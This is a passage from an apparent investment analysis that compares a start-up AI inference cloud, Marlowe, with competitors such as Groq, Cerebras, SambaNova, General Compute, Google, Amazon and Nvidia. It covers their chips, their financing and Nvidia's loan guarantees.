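This loan is encouraging for Marlowe, because Upper90 was willing to finance a fleet built largely on a start-up's chips despite their uncertain resale value. Upper90 limited its risk by tying the later money to demand. Marlowe could probably get similar terms for its Etched racks, but it would have to find customers before it could borrow the full amount.

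The SN50 also needs only air cooling, so General Compute can install it in existing buildings, including those of cryptocurrency miners looking for new tenants. Most of those buildings could not power and cool a Helios rack, so General Compute should find space more easily than Marlowe, though air-cooled racks provide less computing power per square metre.

General Compute's speed claims are hard to interpret. Data Phoenix gives 600 to 700 tokens a second for the SN50, about three times the speed of standard GPUs. The company's July announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *General Compute Secures Up to $400 Million*, claims speeds up to 16 times faster than GPU clouds. If the SN50 runs at 650 tokens a second, these comparisons imply GPU speeds of about 217 and 41 tokens a second, respectively. Both are possible, depending on how many users share the GPU. A SambaNova rack's cost per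 token depends on how many users it can serve at once, which neither comparison indicates.

### Groq before and after the Nvidia deal

Groq has the longest record in this market. It started in 2016 as a chip designer and built a cloud on its own SRAM-based chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs). Developers paid by the token. More than two million were using the service in September 2025, when Groq (2025) announced $750 million of new funding at a post-money valuation of $6.9 billion. Altimeter, one of the investors, has now also backed Marlowe.

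Three months later Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, along with much of the senior team. News reports valued the deal at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion payable at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia still owed nearly $1 billion of that at the end of July 2026.

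Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can list separately. Accounting rules don't let a buyer list skilled staff as an asset, so their value is included in goodwill. Nvidia therefore seems to have paid mostly for the engineers and what it expected to build with them.

The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq kept its cloud and the right to use its own designs. In June 2026 it raised $650 million to expand that cloud, partly from "investors who elected to reinvest" (Groq, 2026), which suggests that it had already paid out much of Nvidia's money to its shareholders. Groq also announced that it would install LPX, Nvidia's new rack of Groq-derived chips, in its data centres.

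In August, Groq (2026) announced another $350 million in funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia planning to take part, and said the money would support clusters of Nvidia hardware for both training and inference. It also joined Nvidia's partner programme, which certifies cloud companies to build to Nvidia's designs. Groq later said it would be among the first to offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks as well as LPX. The reports that Groq has turned to Nvidia hardware are therefore correct, and they come mainly from Groq itself.

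Groq's valuation fell from $6.9 billion to $3.5 billion after it lost a good part of its chip team. Without those engineers, Groq could hardly design a competitive next generation, so the natural replacement for its old LPUs was Nvidia's version of the same chip. Its cloud also kept growing through the upheaval, to more than six million developers and 54 megawatts in 13 data centres. Groq's case does not by itself show that clouds on other chips end up back with Nvidia, though Dina (2026), in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*, treats the halved valuation as a quiet concession that they do.

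Nvidia paid $17 billion for a licence and a team from Groq, while investors valued Groq's remaining cloud business at $3.5 billion, including whatever was left of the $1 billion they had just put in. Most of Groq's value was in designing chips, which Marlowe doesn't do, so Marlowe should expect a valuation closer to that of the cloud business.

Marlowe could also lose a supplier in the same way. If Nvidia or another large company licensed Etched's technology and hired its engineers, Marlowe would still own its racks but might get no new software or second-generation hardware. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in one quarter, so Etched's $21 billion valuation would not deter it, though competition regulators might object. Marlowe could protect itself by asking for spare parts and access to Etched's source code in the purchase contract. Marlowe is safer than Groq was in one respect, because its second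 site does not depend on Etched.

Groq plans to expand from 54 to 200 megawatts in 2027. At Bernstein's estimate of $32 million per megawatt for Rubin racks alone, equipment for the additional 146 megawatts would cost about $4.7 billion, nearly five times what Groq raised this year. LPX racks may cost more or less than Rubin racks, but Groq will clearly have to borrow.

Ticong (2026) warns in *Groq Raises $350M to Expand AI Cloud With NVIDIA Infrastructure* that a customer that moves work to Groq gains a second cloud provider but does not necessarily become less dependent on Nvidia's chips. Marlowe would face the same objection if it filled a later site with Nvidia racks.

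### Cerebras and SambaNova

Cerebras and SambaNova still design their own chips and also sell computing on them. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. The third-generation chip has 44 GB of SRAM, so three could hold the 100 GB model from the earlier examples, which would need about 200 Groq-style chips. With fewer chips, data travels between them far less often, which helps Cerebras generate tokens very quickly.

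OpenAI has agreed to buy $20 billion of computing from Cerebras, covering 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028, according to Sacra. That is about $27 million per megawatt in total, or $9 million a year if all the capacity is available for three years, and more if Cerebras adds it gradually. The AMD site in the previous section's example brings in $7 million per megawatt. OpenAI is therefore willing to pay a good price for computing on unusual chips, at least when they are very fast.

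The agreement with OpenAI is the strongest evidence in this section that a large buyer will commit to a chip outside the Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon families. It also continues Cerebras's pattern of depending on one customer. When Cerebras first filed to go public, it reported revenue of $136 million for the first half of 2024, 87% of it from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Marlowe's reliance on one AI coding company is therefore not unusual for the field, but OpenAI and G42 are far larger than most AI coding companies.

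SambaNova combines SRAM, HBM and ordinary server memory in one system. It sells racks to customers for their own data centres, sells access through a cloud, and supplies General Compute. Investors valued it at $11 billion in July 2026, according to Stanciuc. Seven months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Intel was in talks to buy the company for about $1.6 billion including debt. The increase came largely from investors' growing enthusiasm for inference, since the chips cannot have improved sevenfold in that time. Marlowe raised its seed round amid the same enthusiasm.

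SambaNova and Cerebras also have a cost advantage over Marlowe when they sell computing, because they pay only what it costs to make their chips, while Marlowe pays Etched's or AMD's selling price. If a chip maker sells more through its own cloud, it competes with its customers while controlling who gets new chips first. General Compute already takes that risk with SambaNova. Etched has not announced a cloud of its own and says it sells racks to clouds and AI companies, but Marlowe should want a promise that Etched won't start one.

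### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google and Amazon have by far the largest fleets of non-GPU AI chips. Google has designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for over a decade. It now also offers them to cloud customers who run inference at scale, according to Converge Digest's *Nvidia taps Groq inference IP to scale global AI workloads*. Amazon rents out its own accelerator, Trainium, in the same way.

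Anthropic is the most important outside user of both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. One gigawatt is about 33 times the capacity of a 30-megawatt Marlowe site. In the same month, Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Anthropic also uses Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and it already matches work to chips from all four companies without an intermediary like Marlowe.

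This supports Marlowe's view that Nvidia's software does not lock in every customer. It also shows that the largest developers benefit first. A developer big enough to contract for a gigawatt of computing can afford its own porting team, and Google and Amazon will send engineers to help. Marlowe's natural customers are smaller companies, but they can also rent TPUs and Trainium.

Google and Amazon may well be a greater threat to Marlowe than Nvidia is. Nvidia mostly sells chips, and it would presumably sell some to Marlowe. Google and Amazon sell the same product as Marlowe and have two cost advantages it cannot match.

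The first is the chip maker's profit. Nvidia reported that its computing and networking division earned $62.7 billion of operating income on $88.3 billion of revenue in the three months to July 2026, a margin of 71%. Bernstein estimated that GPUs and their memory account for $18 million of the $47 million that a megawatt of Rubin computing costs. If the same margin applies, about $12.8 million of that $18 million is Nvidia's profit. A cloud that could make an equally good chip at the same cost would pay about $34 million per megawatt, which is within the $32 million to $35 million estimated for a site with AMD's Helios racks. Google and Amazon could therefore already have most of the saving that Marlowe hopes to get by buying from AMD. The comparison is rough because a TPU does not do the same work as a Rubin GPU and Google shares some of the saving with Broadcom.

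The second advantage is cheap credit. In June Nvidia borrowed for five years at an effective rate of 4.6%, and Google and Amazon can borrow on broadly similar terms. Smaller clouds pay much more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% in October 2026, in a week when shares of three neoclouds fell 15% to 20%. Repaying $500 million over five years costs $114 million a year at 4.6% and $149 million at 15%. A company borrowing at the higher rate therefore pays 31% more for the same racks, which could cancel the gains from one or two layers of Marlowe's engineering.

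Marlowe does have some chances to compete with Google and Amazon. Both give priority to their own products and their largest customers, so a mid-sized company may have to wait when computing is scarce. An AI coding company may also hesitate to depend on Google, which sells competing tools. And moving a model to a TPU takes work that Google may not do for a small customer. Marlowe's chances are best during a shortage. In a glut, Google and Amazon could offer spare capacity at prices Marlowe could not match and still make its loan payments.

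### Nvidia's racks with Groq-derived chips

In March 2026, less than three months after the Groq deal, Nvidia introduced LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs to be installed beside racks of Rubin GPUs. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that LPX was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to adopt it.

Nvidia explains how the two racks share the work. A request goes through these steps:

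1. The GPUs do the prefill and store the cache in their large memory.
2. For each new token, the GPUs calculate a layer's attention and send the result to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs hold the layer's "feed-forward" weights in SRAM. These include all the experts and make up most of the model. The LPUs apply them and send their result back.
4. The racks repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and then start on the next token.

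To generate 400 tokens a second for each user, a 94-layer model that makes 188 transfers per token has about 13 microseconds for each transfer and its calculation. Data cannot travel between cities that quickly, so Marlowe could not copy this design by linking an Etched site to an AMD site in another city.

LPX suits only customers who need fast responses. A rack holds 128 GB of SRAM, so a model with two trillion weights at one byte each would fill 16 racks, with 4,096 LPUs. At the roughly 3 kilowatts per tray estimated earlier, the racks would draw about 1.5 megawatts, not counting the GPUs. To justify that much hardware and power, an operator needs many customers who will pay extra for speed. For batch jobs and other work where nobody is waiting, Nvidia recommends Rubin GPUs alone.

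Nvidia claims up to 35 times more output per megawatt than its older GB200 rack when running a two-trillion-weight model at 400 tokens a second per user. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of LPX, because a GB200 can barely run such a model at that speed. Nvidia's revenue estimates are a better guide to what the extra rack adds. Nvidia estimates that an operator could earn up to 5 times as much per megawatt as with GB200 by using Rubin alone, and up to 10 times as much by adding LPX. By those estimates, LPX could as much as double the revenue of a Rubin site, which would be a large gain if customers pay the higher prices that Nvidia assumes.

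LPX supports Marlowe's first premise, because the company with the most to gain from selling one kind of chip for everything decided to sell two. Hadidi's simulation showed no reliable advantage from this particular split at equal power. But Nvidia would hardly have spent $17 billion on the people behind LPX if ordinary GPUs were good enough for fast decode.

Customers who want specialised chips now have less reason to buy elsewhere, because Nvidia sells them too, along with software called Dynamo that assigns work to each chip, and customers have a single company to call when something breaks. Etched's low-delay network is meant for the same customers as LPX, such as trading firms and programmers who want fast responses, so Marlowe's first site will compete directly with LPX if Marlowe sells it on speed. Marlowe has a better chance with customers who want cheap tokens at moderate speeds,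 for whom LPX adds little.

### How Nvidia helps its customers borrow

Nvidia also competes by making its chips easier to pay for. Citing an analysis by The Information, Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds and other large customers. The total consists of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion in direct investments.

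The quarterly report shows where the $164.5 billion comes from:

| Commitment | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Guarantee for OpenAI's data centre site in Ohio | 105.0 |
| Agreements to buy computing from AI clouds | 36.0 |
| Data centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass to others | 20.0 |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | 3.5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total is for one OpenAI site. Only $39.5 billion clearly supports neoclouds. Adding the direct investments brings that to about $47 billion, around 170 times Marlowe's seed round.

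The agreements to buy computing are probably the most useful to a neocloud. The neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity. If another customer offers more, the neocloud can sell the capacity to that customer instead, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks. This gives the neocloud a fallback customer with an excellent credit rating, which lenders want. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of the revenue. AMD's promise to rent Crusoe's chips if nobody else did is similar, but it covered a loan of only $300 million.

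As a rough estimate, suppose a guarantee from Nvidia lets a neocloud borrow at 8% instead of 15%. If it borrows $500 million for racks and repays it over five years, its yearly payments fall from $149 million to $125 million, the same saving as a 16% discount on the racks. Marlowe's hardware would have to be cheaper or better by that much just to match a competitor with Nvidia's support.

In exchange for its guarantee, Nvidia will supply all the AI hardware at the Ohio site, with limited exceptions, for leases that run 20 years. If Nvidia asks neoclouds for similar promises, few of them will be able to mix chips, as Gimlet Labs has complained. That would protect Marlowe from some competition, but it would also shrink the market for AMD's and Etched's racks and leave Marlowe fewer buyers if it ever had to sell its racks.

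Nvidia has good reasons to help finance its customers. Customers other than the largest clouds, including the neoclouds, accounted for $40.3 billion of its $89 billion in data centre revenue in the July quarter. Nvidia has also worked with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others on plans to raise more than $500 billion for computing, according to its August results. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) notes that critics call such deals circular because Nvidia's money helps customers buy Nvidia's chips. AMD has smaller deals of the same kind with TensorWave and Anthropic.

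By October some neoclouds badly needed Nvidia's help. Firmus, an Australian company, had hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, but cancelled its stock market listing when investors balked. Dina reports that Nvidia then discussed investing hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia was also in talks to guarantee billions in debt for Nscale, a young neocloud building a 460-megawatt data centre for Anthropic, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic could walk away if the funding missed a deadline. Even a contract with Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing companies in the world, was not enough for lenders, which is a warning for Marlowe and its unnamed coding company.

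Nvidia's terms then came into question. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that Huang, the chief executive, resigned on 12 November and that the board made Kress, the finance chief, interim head. Kress had challenged some of Huang's bets, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that an earlier plan would have committed $250 billion to the Ohio project.

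A few days later Kress told analysts that the Ohio guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing were under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) presents this as newly public. Kress called it a clarification, not a change of policy, and the quarterly report supports her: it had already stated that each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease begins. She also said Nvidia is looking hard at which kinds of companies it wants to help finance. This matters more, because weaker neoclouds will probably find it harder to get guarantees even though the written terms are the same.

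Over a few years, a more selective Nvidia would help Marlowe, because fewer competitors would have subsidised credit and some of the companies Nvidia turned away might buy from AMD. In the next six months, it is more likely to hurt Marlowe, which needs its loan before the AMD site opens. Lenders who worry about neoclouds in general will not make an exception for a new one with unfamiliar chips. If lenders charged 15% instead of the 10% assumed in the previous section, the largest four-year loan that the site's income could support would fall from $293 million to about $264 million.

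Nvidia could also cut its prices. With a 71% operating margin, it could reduce them by a third and still keep more than half of its revenue as operating profit. That would eliminate AMD's claimed 30% lead in tokens per dollar. Nvidia might do this to stop its largest customers from moving to TPUs or Helios, though it has no reason to give up so much profit because of Marlowe. If it did cut prices, Marlowe would have to match them.

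### Marlowe and its competitors compared

| Company | Chips | Sites | Money raised or committed | Proof in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | Etched, then AMD | Partners may own the buildings | $277 million seed round | None before the first site opens |
| TensorWave | AMD only | Leased space | $350 million Series B | Rents out AMD GPUs; has adopted Helios |
| General Compute | SambaNova, with AMD, Cerebras and Positron in its plans | Space in others' data centres | $15 million seed round; loans of up to $400 million | Service on an older SambaNova chip |
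| Groq | Its own, now adding Nvidia's | 13 data centres, run with partners | $1 billion in 2026 | 54 megawatts; over six million developers |
| Cerebras | Its own | Mostly leased space | $20 billion agreement with OpenAI | Cloud service on its own chips |
| SambaNova | Its own | Its own cloud and customers' sites | $1 billion in 2026 | Cloud service; supplies General Compute |
| Google and Amazon | Their own, and Nvidia's | Owned and leased | Mainly their own cash and cheap debt | Anthropic uses both at very large scale |
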